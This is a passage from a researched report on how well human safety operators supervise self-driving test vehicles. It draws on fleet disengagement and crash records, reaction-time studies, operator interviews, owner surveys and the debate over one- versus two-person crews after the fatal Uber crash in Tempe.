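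Wang and Zhou used the clips to study 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the driver took over. They calculated the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5 percent of cases, it was lowest in the 5 seconds after the takeover rather than the 5 seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after the system had disengaged. Even after a takeover that looks timely on video, the car may therefore keep getting closer to a crash for another second or so. Without a camera on the driver, nobody can tell whether the closest calls followed a long look away.

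### Google's employee trial

The Google employees who tried the company's self-driving cars are probably the people in naturalistic research who most resemble safety operators. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), written when the project was still part of Google, reports that in the fall of 2012 volunteers from outside the project team borrowed Lexus vehicles for the freeway part of their commute. They merged onto the freeway themselves, settled into one lane and switched on the automation.

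Google told the volunteers that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention all the time. They promised in writing to do so and knew cameras were filming them. According to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*, Google also warned them it would take the car away if they broke the rules.

The volunteers loved the cars. One woman said she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. Fortune (2016) reported that a man who had joined only because he liked gadgets, and who thought the project was "stupid," later didn't want to give the car back. But the video showed people ignoring the rules. One turned around at 65 mph and searched the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone.

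In 2017, Waymo showed reporters footage of drivers napping, putting on makeup and using their phones at up to 56 mph, according to a Reuters report that Core77 quotes. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, called the findings "pretty scary" and said the drivers found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them. In 2019, Business Insider reported that, according to Krafcik, Google had shut the project down after one employee fell asleep at about 55 mph.

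Accounts of the trial differ on its date and size. Google's account dates it to 2012 and Krafcik's retellings to 2013. Jalopnik describes a "handful" of employees, while Chris Urmson, who led the project, said in 2016 that 140 employees had tested the cars, though perhaps not all in the same trial. CleanTechnica's *Google/Waymo Stopped Testing Level 3 Self-Driving Tech After Testers Literally Fell Asleep* (2017) calls the system Level 3, but users had to watch the road throughout, as Level 2 drivers do.

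Google never published how many people in the trial broke the rules or how often. It also had a commercial reason to repeat the story, because it makes competitors' driver-assistance products look unsafe. But Google gave up a product that its testers liked, which suggests that it took the footage seriously. Waymo says that the company also made this choice because it wanted to serve people who can't drive.

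The trial is a warning for test fleets because Google had taken several obvious precautions. It had told the volunteers about the risk, obtained a written promise, installed cameras and, by Jalopnik's account, threatened a penalty. Unlike safety operators, the volunteers were commuters with no professional training, and their jobs did not depend on watching the road. Google also seems to have found the problem by reviewing the video, whereas Uber's managers later seldom reviewed their own operators' video. Waymo gave up on having customers supervise its cars, but it still employs people to do so during testing.

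## What fleet records show about missed failures

Companies that test self-driving cars in California have to tell the state each year how often automated control ended, and companies across the United States have to report crashes to the federal government. These records cover far more driving by trained operators than any experiment. But they leave out failures that an operator missed and that didn't lead to a crash, because nobody has to report those.

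### What companies have to report

A company's annual disengagement report to California lists its automated miles for each month and details of each disengagement, such as the type of road, the weather and the cause. Test cars drove 3,945,171 miles in California with a safety driver in the year to November 2024, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). California DMV (2026) reported that cars with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in the following year.

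Companies report crashes separately. California requires a report for every crash involving a test car. Since 2021, NHTSA has also required companies nationwide to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use at impact or in the 30 seconds before it.

*Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* counts 5,326 disengagements that companies reported for September 2014 to January 2017. That number would be the same whether operators had also missed 50 or 5,000 failures that had no consequences. Vasquez's longest look away in Tempe, on her first lap, would not have appeared in a disengagement or accident report even if the software had misjudged something harmless during that time.

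Missed failures can also make a fleet's published record look better. Suppose two fleets use the same software, which fails once every 1,000 miles, and each drives 100,000 miles. One fleet's operators catch 99 of the 100 failures, so the company reports 1,010 miles per disengagement. The other fleet's operators catch only 50, so their company reports 2,000, and its software appears nearly twice as good.

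This makes miles per disengagement, the usual headline figure, hard to interpret. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog criticized Nuro because its average fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025. The software may have gotten worse, but Nuro may also have chosen harder routes or made testing safer by telling its operators to step in sooner. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) calls disengagements a "messy statistic" because different teams report different things. Google, for example, reported an operator's takeover only if safety had required it.

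Researchers have mostly used California's disengagement reports to study the cars, and their work cannot recover failures that the companies never recorded. U.S. DOT's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) sorts the disengagements by cause. Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018), in *Autonomous vehicles’ disengagements*, analyzed trends and triggers and found several shortcomings in the reporting rules. Sinha, Chand and colleagues (2021), in *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California*, put the reports from 2014 to 2019 into a consistent format because the originals were cumbersome to analyze.

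### How fast operators respond to an alert

California's reports once included a direct measure of operators' performance, the time they took to assume control. Dinges and Durisek (2019), in *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time*, studied the figures for 2015 to 2017 and noted that only early versions of the report required these times.

In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) analyzed the first round of reports, which covered September 2014 to November 2015. Seven companies filed reports, but only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact reaction times. Others gave upper limits such as "less than 1 second," which the researchers could not use, and Tesla reported no disengagements.

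| | Google | Mercedes-Benz |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction times to system failures | 165 | 487 |
| Mean | 0.83 seconds | 0.84 seconds |
| Standard deviation | 0.53 seconds | 0.90 seconds |
| Disengagements per 1,000 miles | About 1.1 | About 980 |
| Correlation of reaction time with the company's total miles | 0.161 | 0.122 |

Later researchers got similar averages. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) gives a range of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds across three studies, including those by Dixit's team and by Dinges and Durisek. All three used California's reports, so their agreement doesn't show that the companies measured the times correctly.

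These operators were about three times as fast as the participants in Zhang's meta-analysis, who took 2.72 seconds on average. That is plausible for trained people who kept their hands near the wheel and were not playing a game. The averages for Google and Mercedes-Benz are also nearly identical, although Mercedes-Benz's cars disengaged about once a mile and Google's about once every 900 miles. Operators who rarely got an alert apparently responded as fast as those who got one every few minutes.

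Some responses took much longer than average. Mercedes-Benz's standard deviation is larger than its mean, which is possible only if a few times were very long. If the times follow a lognormal curve, as assumed earlier for takeover times, one Mercedes-Benz operator in 20 took longer than about 2.4 seconds, and one in 100 took longer than 4.4 seconds. The figures for Google are 1.8 and 2.7 seconds. Vasquez took 3 seconds to respond to an alert earlier on the Tempe trip, which would put her among the slowest 3 percent on the Mercedes-Benz curve.

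Reaction times rose as the companies drove more miles, which Dixit and colleagues attribute to growing trust in the cars. The correlations are statistically significant but small. Miles explain 1.5 percent of the variation in reaction times at Mercedes-Benz and 2.6 percent at Google. At either company, reactions were about 0.1 seconds slower for each increase of one standard deviation in miles, and a car at 45 mph travels roughly 7 feet in that time.

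Trust is only one possible explanation. The remaining failures may have become less urgent as the software improved, and people take over more slowly when they have more time. The correlation also uses the whole company's miles, so it can't show whether any individual operator reacted more slowly with experience.

Dixit and colleagues also found that in months when the system disengaged by itself more often per mile, operators took over more often on their own initiative, with a correlation of 0.73. They infer that operators trust the car less after seeing it fail. But bad software would increase both kinds of disengagement even if operators' trust never changed. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz separated the two kinds, so much of the correlation could come from the very large difference between those two companies.

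A more basic problem is that the reaction times themselves may be unreliable. California measured them from when the car alerted the operator to a technology failure to when the operator "assumed manual control," which one company could take to mean touching the wheel and another to mean steering. The companies timed their own employees, and some results are implausible. Volkswagen once reported a reaction time of nearly four hours, presumably by mistake.

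Reaction times are also missing for the failures most like the one in Tempe. California's definition measures reaction time from an alert, and an operator who notices a problem unaided gets no alert. Such takeovers are common. Operators initiated about half of Waymo's disengagements in a sample from 2014 to 2016, and a quarter in a later sample from California, according to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*. The reaction times are good evidence that trained operators respond quickly to alerts, but they are almost no evidence of how often operators miss a failure that comes without one.

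### Crashes with an operator on board

Crash reports include some missed failures, but these are hard to find. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode, not counting the crash that killed Herzberg. Another vehicle struck the test car in 33 of them, 25 times from behind and 8 from the side. In two more, a pedestrian vandalized a stopped car.

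In the remaining two cases, Uber's car was the one that hit something. In one, it struck a bent post that leaned from a bicycle lane into the car's lane. This looks like a missed failure, since neither the software nor the operator avoided the post, but the NTSB doesn't say where the operator was looking. In the other, the operator was paying attention and took over when an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, but hit a parked car after steering away.

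In February 2018, the crash list alone would have given a supervisor little reason to worry about operators' attention, although Uber had already caught 18 of them using phones. One probable miss in 18 months looks like a good record, given how often operators may have had to step in. By March 2018, the fleet had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. If the cars needed help every 13 miles there, as reports suggested for the fleet, operators would have stepped in about 43,000 times on that route alone.

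California's early crash reports show a similar pattern. Dixit and colleagues list 12 crashes between September 2014 and February 2016. In seven of them, the test car was standing still, and an operator could have done little to avoid being hit. In three others, the operator had switched off the automation moments before the crash. In one of those three, a Cruise car hit a stationary vehicle in January 2016. Dixit and colleagues do not count that crash as the automated car's fault, but a software failure may well have made the operator take over.

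The researchers blame the automation for only one of the 12 crashes. On February 14, 2016, a Google car moved into the path of a bus that its software had predicted would give way. Google's crash report says that the operator had seen the bus in the mirror and had also expected it to slow or stop. This report is unusually informative because it shows that the operator was watching and made the same mistake as the software, so a camera tracking the operator's eyes would not have detected a problem.

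Few crash reports make clear what the operator could have done. NHTSA's crash data include standard details such as the car's speed and what it hit, but not where the operator was looking or when the hazard came into view. That information appears, if at all, in the company's written narrative, which the company can ask NHTSA to withhold as confidential.

Tesla withheld the narratives from its public crash reports for 2025, when its robotaxis carried passengers in Austin, Texas, with an employee on board as a monitor. The public entries therefore confirm that crashes happened with a monitor present but don't show whether the monitor had time to act. A monitor could have prevented a robotaxi from rolling into a post but couldn't have stopped another driver from hitting it while it was stationary, and without a narrative it is hard to tell such cases apart. Dividing Tesla's crashes by its miles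 would give a crash rate for the car and monitor together, but not the probability that the monitor misses a failure.

Tesla has been more open about a different fleet. *Article 39*, its summary of evidence for Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in Europe, reports more than 793,000 miles of engineering tests in eight countries without a collision "due to FSD (Supervised) performance." The true rate of such collisions could still be as high as one every 265,000 miles, at 95 percent confidence. This excludes any collision that Tesla attributed to something else. Tesla also doesn't report in the summary how often its testers had to intervene, so the result could reflect good software, good supervision or both.

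### How better software can make testing more dangerous

*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) argues that a company should judge the car and the operator as one system. Before testing on public roads, the company should be able to show that its operators are alert enough to respond in time, that they respond correctly, and that the car fails in ways a person can realistically supervise. The last requirement implies that failures can be too rare for a person to supervise well, which most people would not expect.

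The rate of missed failures is the car's failure rate multiplied by the operator's probability of missing a failure. The table uses invented figures to show how this rate can change as the software improves.

| | Miles between failures | Miss probability | Miles between missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early software | 100 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| Improved software, operators still fairly attentive | 10,000 | 5% | 200,000 |
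| Improved software, operators much less attentive | 10,000 | 20% | 50,000 |

The improved software fails a hundredth as often. Testing becomes twice as safe if operators go from missing one failure in 1,000 to missing one in 20, but twice as dangerous if they miss one in five. The risk is unchanged if they miss one in 10, which is 100 times the original rate.

A formula makes this easier to test. Suppose the miss probability, m, rises steadily as the number of failures per mile, F, falls, so that m = cF^(−e), where c is a constant and e measures how strongly operators react to rarity. Then:

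missed failures per mile = F × cF^(−e) = cF^(1−e)

Better software makes testing safer if e is less than 1 and more dangerous if e is more than 1. In the table, e is about 0.85 between the first and second rows and about 1.15 between the first and third. Whether better software makes testing safer therefore depends on a fairly small difference in how operators respond as failures become rarer.

The danger can't keep growing as the software improves, because the share of failures that operators miss can't exceed 100 percent. In the example, software that failed less than once every 100,000 miles would be safer than the early software even if the operator missed every failure. Koopman therefore expects the worst period to come in the middle of development, which he calls the "valley of degraded supervision." Early on, the car fails often, so operators expect trouble, and the main risks are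 clumsy responses and fatigue. In the middle period, the car still fails too often to be safe alone but too rarely to keep operators alert. Later, the car rarely needs help, and its own warnings may catch many of the remaining failures.

Koopman and Osyk have not shown that any fleet has been in this valley. The curves that Koopman uses to illustrate it are hypothetical, and nobody has published the miss probabilities needed to replace them. In laboratory studies, people miss more failures when failures are rare, but this doesn't establish that the effect is large enough to produce the valley.

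The formula also gives all failures equal weight, although a missed failure may be harmless on an empty street and fatal in front of a pedestrian. If engineers fix the common, mild failures first, the remaining ones could be more dangerous on average, and testing could become more harmful even with fewer missed failures. The opposite could happen if engineers first fixed the failures most likely to hurt someone.

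### Templeton's case for safety operators

In *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, Brad Templeton uses the same multiplication to defend safety operators. He argues that a company can improve the car and its operators until together they are as safe as an ordinary driver. At that point, he says, testing endangers the public no more than pizza delivery, which people accept for a much smaller benefit.

He estimates that ordinary drivers have one small ding every 100,000 miles and one death every 80 million. If every missed failure in the table caused at least a ding and nothing else did, the fleet with 200,000 miles between missed failures would go twice as far between accidents as an ordinary driver, and the fleet with 50,000 would go half as far. The table doesn't show how many of those accidents would be fatal.

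Templeton is more optimistic than Koopman partly because he expects the errors of the car and the operator to be mostly independent, or even to offset each other. The car has more trouble in complicated traffic, where operators also tend to be more careful. Suppose a car has 100 failures in a million miles, 80 of them in complicated traffic, which makes up a tenth of its miles. If operators miss 1 percent of failures in complicated traffic and 10 percent elsewhere, they will miss about 3 in total. Multiplying the 100 failures by the operators' average miss probability over all miles, 9.1 percent, would instead give about 9.

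Google's collision with the bus is a counterexample, since the car and the operator made the same mistake for the same reason. A pedestrian in dark clothing could also be hard for both to recognize, although Uber's sensors detected Herzberg without trouble. The car's and operator's errors probably offset each other in some failures and reinforce each other in others, and Templeton gives no data on which is more common.

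Templeton also points to airline pilots, who supervise automation well, but admits that they usually have plenty of time to fix a problem. His comparison with cruise control is better. Drivers have to correct it every few miles, which keeps them alert. But this supports Koopman's argument as much as Templeton's, because it implies that drivers would be less alert if the corrections became rare. Templeton accepts this implication, which is the reason for his own "valley of danger."

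The early Californian record gives his optimism some support. In the first reporting period, test cars drove 460,097 automated miles, and none of the ten reported crashes was the automated car's fault. Google also simulated 69 occasions when its operators had taken over for safety reasons, and concluded that 13 would have ended in a collision without the takeover.

Those 13 cases are the closest thing in the public record to a test of real operators handling real failures. The operators caught all 13, and no failure of Google's software in that period led to a crash they should have prevented. But with only 13 cases, the miss probability could still be as high as 21 percent, at 95 percent confidence. In the table, the difference between 5 and 20 percent determines whether better software makes testing safer or more dangerous, so Google's result is consistent with either outcome. The result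 also depends on Google's own simulations.

Templeton and Koopman therefore disagree more about what a company must prove than about the facts. Templeton thinks that testing on public roads is necessary and that companies should improve their operators as they go. Koopman and Osyk want evidence that the operators can cope with the car's current failures, and Koopman would have companies revisit that evidence as the software matures. The second position is more demanding and easier to defend while nobody knows the miss probability. Uber had no such evidence and learned how one operator actually worked only after Herzberg's death.

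### Data that could settle the question

Companies could use recordings they already make to estimate the probability that an operator misses a failure. Google simulated only the failures its operators had caught. To find the ones they missed, reviewers would have to examine driving in which nobody intervened and look for moments when the software misread the scene or planned something dangerous. They should do this without knowing when the operator took over, so that they don't just rediscover the disengagements.

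Suppose reviewers find 40 failures that called for a takeover in a random sample of driving, and the operators intervened in 38 of them. The estimated miss probability is 2 in 40, or 5 percent. Cases where the operator saw the problem and correctly judged that they could wait should not count as misses, and video of the operator's face would help to separate these from cases where the operator never looked. Companies already collect some of the necessary information. Uber, for example, asked its operators to mark each takeover on a tablet as "Critical" or merely as odd behavior by the software.

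One estimate would show how good the operators were at that moment, but not whether better software makes them worse. To find that out, a company would have to repeat the exercise as its cars improved, preferably with the same routes and operators, and estimate e by comparing the miss probability with the failure rate. A value well below 1 would support Templeton's confidence, and a value above 1 would mean that the fleet had entered Koopman's valley.

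Fifty failures would usually be enough to distinguish operators who miss 5 percent of failures from those who miss 20 percent. The first group would be expected to miss two or three, and the second about ten. A company that treated six or more misses as a sign of trouble would be wrong less than 5 percent of the time in either case. At one failure every 10,000 miles, 50 failures would take about 500,000 miles. The companies testing in California together drove nearly eight times that distance with safety drivers on board in the year to November 2024.

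## What operators and drivers say about the work

Video can show that an operator looked down, but not whether the operator was bored, tired or following a manager's instructions. Two research teams have interviewed safety operators about their work, and journalists have spoken to others.

### The people interviewed

For *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project* (2024), Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst interviewed the six operators of Mi-Link twice each and their trainer once. Mi-Link was an automated electric minibus that carried passengers in Oxfordshire, England, in 2023. The researchers' university, UWE Bristol, was a partner in the project. The operators were all bus drivers with 4 to 16 years' experience, and their employer, First Bus, had chosen them partly on their records of collisions and complaints.

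In the first stage of the trial, the minibus circled a business park in about 12 minutes at up to 20 mph. In the second, it made a 40-minute round trip to a railway station at up to 40 mph. The operators supervised the automation, took over when necessary and looked after the passengers. They usually worked two days a week, from 7 a.m. to 6:30 p.m., in pairs that swapped seats every hour or two.

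For *Work with AI and Work for AI*, researchers interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight Chinese companies in 2022, each for about an hour by voice call. The drivers had six months to five and a half years of experience, mostly on city streets. Nine had already left the job, which may have made them more candid.

### Concentration, boredom and fatigue

All six Mi-Link operators said they were never bored and had no trouble concentrating. In China, 24 of the 26 operators said supervising the car took more attention than driving it. Few said their attention declined, even over long periods, and some said it improved.

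The operators' working conditions may explain much of the apparent conflict between these answers and the laboratory evidence on vigilance. In the first stage of the Mi-Link trial, three operators reported taking control two to four times a lap, or once every 3 to 6 minutes, not counting places where they always had to. The Chinese operators typically drove for no more than an hour at a time. They also had to watch for cars behind them, because their own cars braked so cautiously that other drivers might hit them from behind. Flower and colleagues suggest that the minibus's limitations helped the operators perform better than they might have with a perfect vehicle. Fridman's team gave much the same explanation for why the Autopilot drivers in its study were attentive.

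The two groups differed on fatigue. The Mi-Link operators felt less tired than after an ordinary bus shift, partly because they shared the driving and handled no cash. One of the Chinese operators called the work "very brain-intensive" and felt very tired by the end of the day. The Mi-Link operators had reason to be positive, because supervising was new to them, the work lasted 12 weeks, and they were keen to take part in later stages.

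The operators began with two-hour stints, cut these to one hour because the work was intense, and went back to two hours within four days. Most said they could do two or three hours, since they drove for four at a time on ordinary buses. Flower and colleagues conclude that longer stints may be possible on similarly varied routes. This conclusion relies on the operators' judgment of their own concentration, which the Macquarie experiment suggests is unreliable.

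The claim that the job is boring comes mostly from people who don't do it. After the Tempe crash, Claims Journal quoted Eran Sandhaus, a former vice president at the car-parts company Aptiv, as saying it was "really boring to drive a vehicle that you're not driving." The same article described eight-hour shifts and a staffing agency's ad offering operators $20 an hour to monitor software "with constant focus." An eight-hour shift in a car that rarely fails may well be duller than a 12-minute loop in a minibus that needs help every few minutes, but neither interview study included operators of such a car in the United States.

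### A colleague on board

The Mi-Link operators liked having a colleague who could talk to the passengers. One also found it useful to watch his colleague supervise the minibus. By the second stage, most felt confident enough to work alone, and the company let them choose.

The operators were judging whether they needed help. A colleague may also make an operator less likely to pick up a phone, but an operator who feels attentive has little reason to think of that benefit. Flower and colleagues list constant company among the conditions that may have reduced the risk of inattention. Engineers from Fusion Processing, which built the automation, were often on board too.

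### How operators learn to wait

Some Mi-Link operators were frightened at first, and one took over at every junction and roundabout. Another said that by the second stage operators took over only once or twice a lap, although the laps were more than three times as long.

The software had improved, but the operators had also become more willing to wait. One operator described the minibus going up on the kerb at a roundabout and thinking it shouldn't be doing that, but not taking over immediately because "it usually corrects itself." Some of the Volvo drivers reasoned the same way before they hit the garbage bag. Flower and colleagues report that the service ran without any safety incidents or near misses, so the late response described in the interview was apparently not included in the trial's safety record.

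The Chinese operators said they learned the car's limits mainly through experience. One had been told that the radar often missed low objects, but remembered this only after being startled by such an object. This is a good reason to stage faults in training instead of describing them.

New software made these operators more careful. Engineers gave them only a rough idea of what had changed, and one release had so many strange problems that an operator felt "very unsafe" and paid very close attention. This fits the laboratory finding that people monitor automation better when its reliability keeps changing.

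Reporting a fault did not always get it fixed. One operator had reported the same problem at the same intersection several times. That operator was not much better off than the Mountain View driver, who could only tell his friends about the swerve.

### Instructions to step in later

Employers differ on when they want operators to take over. One Chinese operator's company asked for fewer takeovers so that engineers could see what the car would do, while another operator's manager wanted a takeover as soon as anything felt wrong. A third operator admitted to occasionally letting the car behave strangely on an empty road out of curiosity. The operators said that in an emergency they would follow their instincts rather than the company's preference. Twenty-one of the 26 said they would rather take control in a risky situation even if the car might be handling it correctly.

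The most serious allegations concern Tesla. In 2024 Business Insider interviewed nine current and former test drivers from Tesla's Project Rodeo, as well as three engineers. Most asked to remain anonymous, according to The Drive's *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever*. Members of the "critical intervention" team let the software drive and stepped in only to prevent a collision. Electrek reported that they said Tesla trained them to wait as long as possible, and the engineers said waiting produced more data. Some drivers said they felt pressured, according to Telematics Wire's *Tesla’s Project Rodeo Uses High-Risk Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2024). None of those interviewed had been in a crash linked to the software.

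The evidence for these instructions varies in strength.

| Company | When operators should step in | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, before the Tempe crash | Only when a collision is imminent | Policy documented by the NTSB |
| Argo AI | After the car has met a real situation, but before it gets too close | Public statement by its president |
| Mi-Link | Whenever in doubt | The trainer's account |
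| Unnamed Chinese companies | Later at some, earlier at others | Individual operators' accounts |
| Tesla, "critical intervention" team | As late as possible | Allegations by mostly anonymous drivers, with a rationale from engineers |

Uber's documented policy makes the Tesla allegations more plausible but does not confirm them.

Waiting on purpose could use up much of the time an operator has. By the estimate given earlier for a driver watching the road, about one person in eight would be too slow to meet a 2.7-second limit like the one in Tempe. If operators wait one second first, they have only 1.7 seconds left, and nearly half would be too slow. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because an operator who has seen the hazard can use the second to get ready. A deliberate wait can also look just like a lapse in the car's data, so a company measuring lapses has to know what it told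 its operators to do.

### Blame and candor

Chinese law held the operator responsible for the car even when the automation was driving. One operator said that his company paid compensation when the car broke a traffic law, but could not restore the points he lost on his license. Eight operators said that their companies would punish or even fire them for an accident, and two-thirds considered the company's way of assigning responsibility unfair. One said that operators who take over just before a crash may share the blame for it, but have failed at their job if they don't take over.

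Another operator's company was more lenient if the automation was on, unless the operator had been distracted, for example by sleeping or using a phone. Such a rule gives operators a strong reason not to admit lapses, and *Work with AI and Work for AI* acknowledges that its participants may have been reluctant to do so. Neither interview study reports an operator admitting to phone use at the wheel, although Uber's spot checks had caught 18 people doing it.

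Some of the Mi-Link operators said they were entirely responsible for the minibus, and others thought the automation shared the responsibility. Their trainer suggested that if an operator lost concentration, the minibus "should do the right thing in any case." This is risky for an operator to believe, because the operator is there for the times when the minibus doesn't do the right thing.

### What owners admit

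Car owners can admit to more than safety operators can, because they can't lose their jobs over an anonymous survey. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports a 2021 phone and online survey of 604 American owners who regularly used Cadillac's hands-free Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist or Tesla's Autopilot. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) paid for the study.

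The table shows the percentage of users who said they did each activity at least sometimes while driving, with the system on and off.

| Activity | Super Cruise (on / off) | ProPILOT Assist (on / off) | Autopilot (on / off) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texting | 49 / 14 | 19 / 10 | 44 / 18 |
| Watching videos | 5 / 4 | 9 / 4 | 20 / 8 |
| Looking away for more than a few seconds | 54 / 12 | 22 / 10 | 44 / 19 |
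| Sleeping | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 10 / 6 |

In IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), the share of owners who said they were comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road was 53 percent for Super Cruise, 42 percent for Autopilot and 12 percent for ProPILOT Assist. Most of these owners had free-flowing highways in mind. The title overstates this result, because the answers show how many owners felt comfortable, not how many had stopped watching or for how long.

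In the survey, 76 percent of Super Cruise users thought it was safe to look away for more than a few seconds with the system on, compared with 9 percent with it off. Many evidently look away because they think the car can cope, which supports the sampling explanation better than the idea that monitoring tires them.

The differences between brands are harder to interpret because Cadillac owners were older and mostly answered by phone, while Tesla owners were younger and mostly answered online. Mueller and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of a system's design from the effect of who buys it.

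Some of the answers are also inconsistent. Among Super Cruise users, 38 percent said they groomed themselves at least sometimes with the system on, and 9 percent said they did with it off. At least 29 percent must therefore groom themselves more often with the system on, but only 11 percent said they did. And 6 percent of Autopilot users, about 12 people, said they at least sometimes slept while driving with Autopilot off. Some may have meant nodding off, but others probably answered carelessly. The survey is better evidence that people do these things more with automation than of how many people do them.

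### Checking what people say against video

Owners report looking away more with the automation on, and video shows the same. How long they look away is harder to compare. In MIT's video of 14 Super Cruise users, glances down or toward the center screen lasted 1.34 seconds on average, while more than half of the Super Cruise users in the survey admitted to looking away for more than a few seconds. Both could be accurate, because a short average can include a few long looks and the survey doesn't show how often the long looks happen. MIT's screening may also have excluded the least careful drivers.

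Nearly all the Chinese safety operators said supervising took more attention than driving, while many owners used automation to do other things. Operators may really be more attentive, because they work with unfinished software on busy streets and are paid to watch the road. They also risk more by admitting lapses, so they may underreport them. Neither team compared what operators said with video of them at work, so we can't tell from the interviews how much of the difference is due to attention and how much to underreporting.

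In Tempe, video contradicted Vasquez's account of where her phone was. But she gave that account after a fatal crash, so her case is weak evidence of how honest other operators are in a research interview.

Even honest people cannot report a lapse they didn't notice. In the survey, 48 percent of Autopilot users remembered having to intervene suddenly because the car had done something unexpected. Of those, 16 percent, or about 8 percent of all the Autopilot users, said they had been doing something that took their eyes off the road the last time it happened. These figures would leave out a driver who was reading a message and didn't notice the car drift out of its lane and back.

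## One operator or two in a test car

A colleague in the passenger seat can see a lapse that the operator doesn't notice or won't admit. In 2018 most companies testing self-driving cars seem to have put two people in each car, although the second person's main job was usually to watch a screen.

### How a two-person crew divided the work

When Rafaela Vasquez began training at Uber in 2017, every test car carried two people. The one in the driver's seat watched the road, ready to take over. The one in the passenger seat, called the event tagger, used a laptop to monitor the car's path and note anything unusual in the software's behavior or the traffic, according to the NTSB.

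For *Almost Everyone Uses Two People For Testing Autonomous Cars Except Uber*, Jalopnik contacted all 52 companies with a Californian testing permit days after the Tempe crash. The article doesn't report how many replied, but most of those that did used two people. At Ford and its partner Argo AI, the passenger monitored the software on a laptop while the driver watched the road. Toyota's two operators talked to each other constantly. Nissan put a test engineer in the passenger seat or the back.

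Waymo was the only company that reported using single drivers. It had started in 2015, after six years of development and a million miles. It used them only in cars whose hardware and software it had already validated, and still sent two people when the equipment, the driver, the city or the type of road was new.

Waymo's policy provides the most supervision where the car is most likely to fail. But people monitor a machine worst when it rarely fails, so Waymo was removing the second operator just as the first was becoming more likely to miss a failure. That could still be reasonable if failures had become rare enough.

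### Why Uber switched to one operator

Uber merged the two jobs in September and October 2017, reducing the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had just installed a tablet that made tagging simpler. Uber told the NTSB that one person could now do both jobs and that the change let it run more test cars. Vasquez, who had started as a tagger, began training as a single operator on October 25.

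The NTSB objected that switching to a single operator gave that person more to do. The tablet had simplified tagging, but a lone operator now occasionally had to look away from the road to use it. The NTSB also objected that Uber had removed a safeguard. A second operator could have noticed a hazard and acted to prevent a crash, and their presence would have reminded the driver of the driver's duties. Uber had already switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking and rarely reviewed its cabin video, so little else could catch an operator's mistake.

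The extra work does not explain the Tempe crash, because Vasquez was not using the tablet just before the impact, according to its data. The loss of the second operator as a safeguard is more relevant. A tagger busy with a laptop might also have missed Elaine Herzberg, but would almost certainly have noticed a television show playing for 39 minutes in the next seat.

Removing the tagger also weakened Uber's supervision. Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, and managers usually checked the video only after such a report. An operator who worked alone had no colleague in the car to report them. The lack of complaints about Vasquez during the months she worked alone is therefore weaker evidence that she behaved well than it would have been if she had worked with a partner.

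When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it again put two people in each car and called them "mission specialists". The one in the driver's seat only had to watch the road and take over when needed. The other did the tagging and also watched the road, and Uber trained the two to communicate. According to The Truth About Cars' *Uber Eager to Restart Autonomous Testing, This Time With Two Safety Drivers*, Uber seemed to be counting on at least one of them watching the road at any time. Having two people makes that more likely but can't guarantee it, because the second specialist still has to look at a tablet.

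### Pennsylvania's guidance for faster roads

Pennsylvania published guidance on testing in July 2018, and officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced it. Koopman, who had advised the state on the guidance, says in *Amid AV safety concerns, regulators focus on humans behind the wheel* that it requires two drivers above 25 mph. His summary leaves out that, according to the NTSB, a company could instead use a single operator with enhanced training if it submitted the training plan for review.

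The guidance was voluntary, but by the time the NTSB published its report in November 2019, all six companies testing in Pennsylvania had obtained a permit and were using two operators. Uber used two even though it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters.

A speed threshold makes sense because speed largely determines how long a person has to react. In the earlier example of a truck stopped 250 feet ahead, an operator traveling at 45 mph has 2.3 seconds before hard braking must begin. At 25 mph, the car travels 37 feet per second and needs only about 31 feet to stop, so the operator has about 6 seconds. A lone operator who looks away for 3 seconds can still stop in time at the lower speed.

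Arizona set no requirements for operators beyond those for ordinary drivers, and the NTSB does not list a second person among California's conditions for a testing permit. The NTSB asked states to require a plan for managing operators' inattention but did not recommend a fixed crew size, so companies can argue that something other than a second person would work just as well.

### What a second person might contribute

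The best-supported benefit of a second person is that they can take over the side tasks. In the complacency experiments, people were much worse at catching the automation's failures when they had other tasks to do. A passenger who does all the typing removes a competing task even if they never look at the road. But a company could get much of this benefit with one person, for example by letting the operator record spoken notes for someone else to write up after the drive.

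A passenger may also spot hazards that the driver misses. *Team Vigilance* (Garcia, Baldwin and colleagues, 2011) reports that teams monitoring simulated drones detected more targets than people working alone, consistent with earlier studies. *The Independence And Interdependence Of Coacting Observers* (2016) reports a similar result for pairs who watched a display for drones on a collision course.

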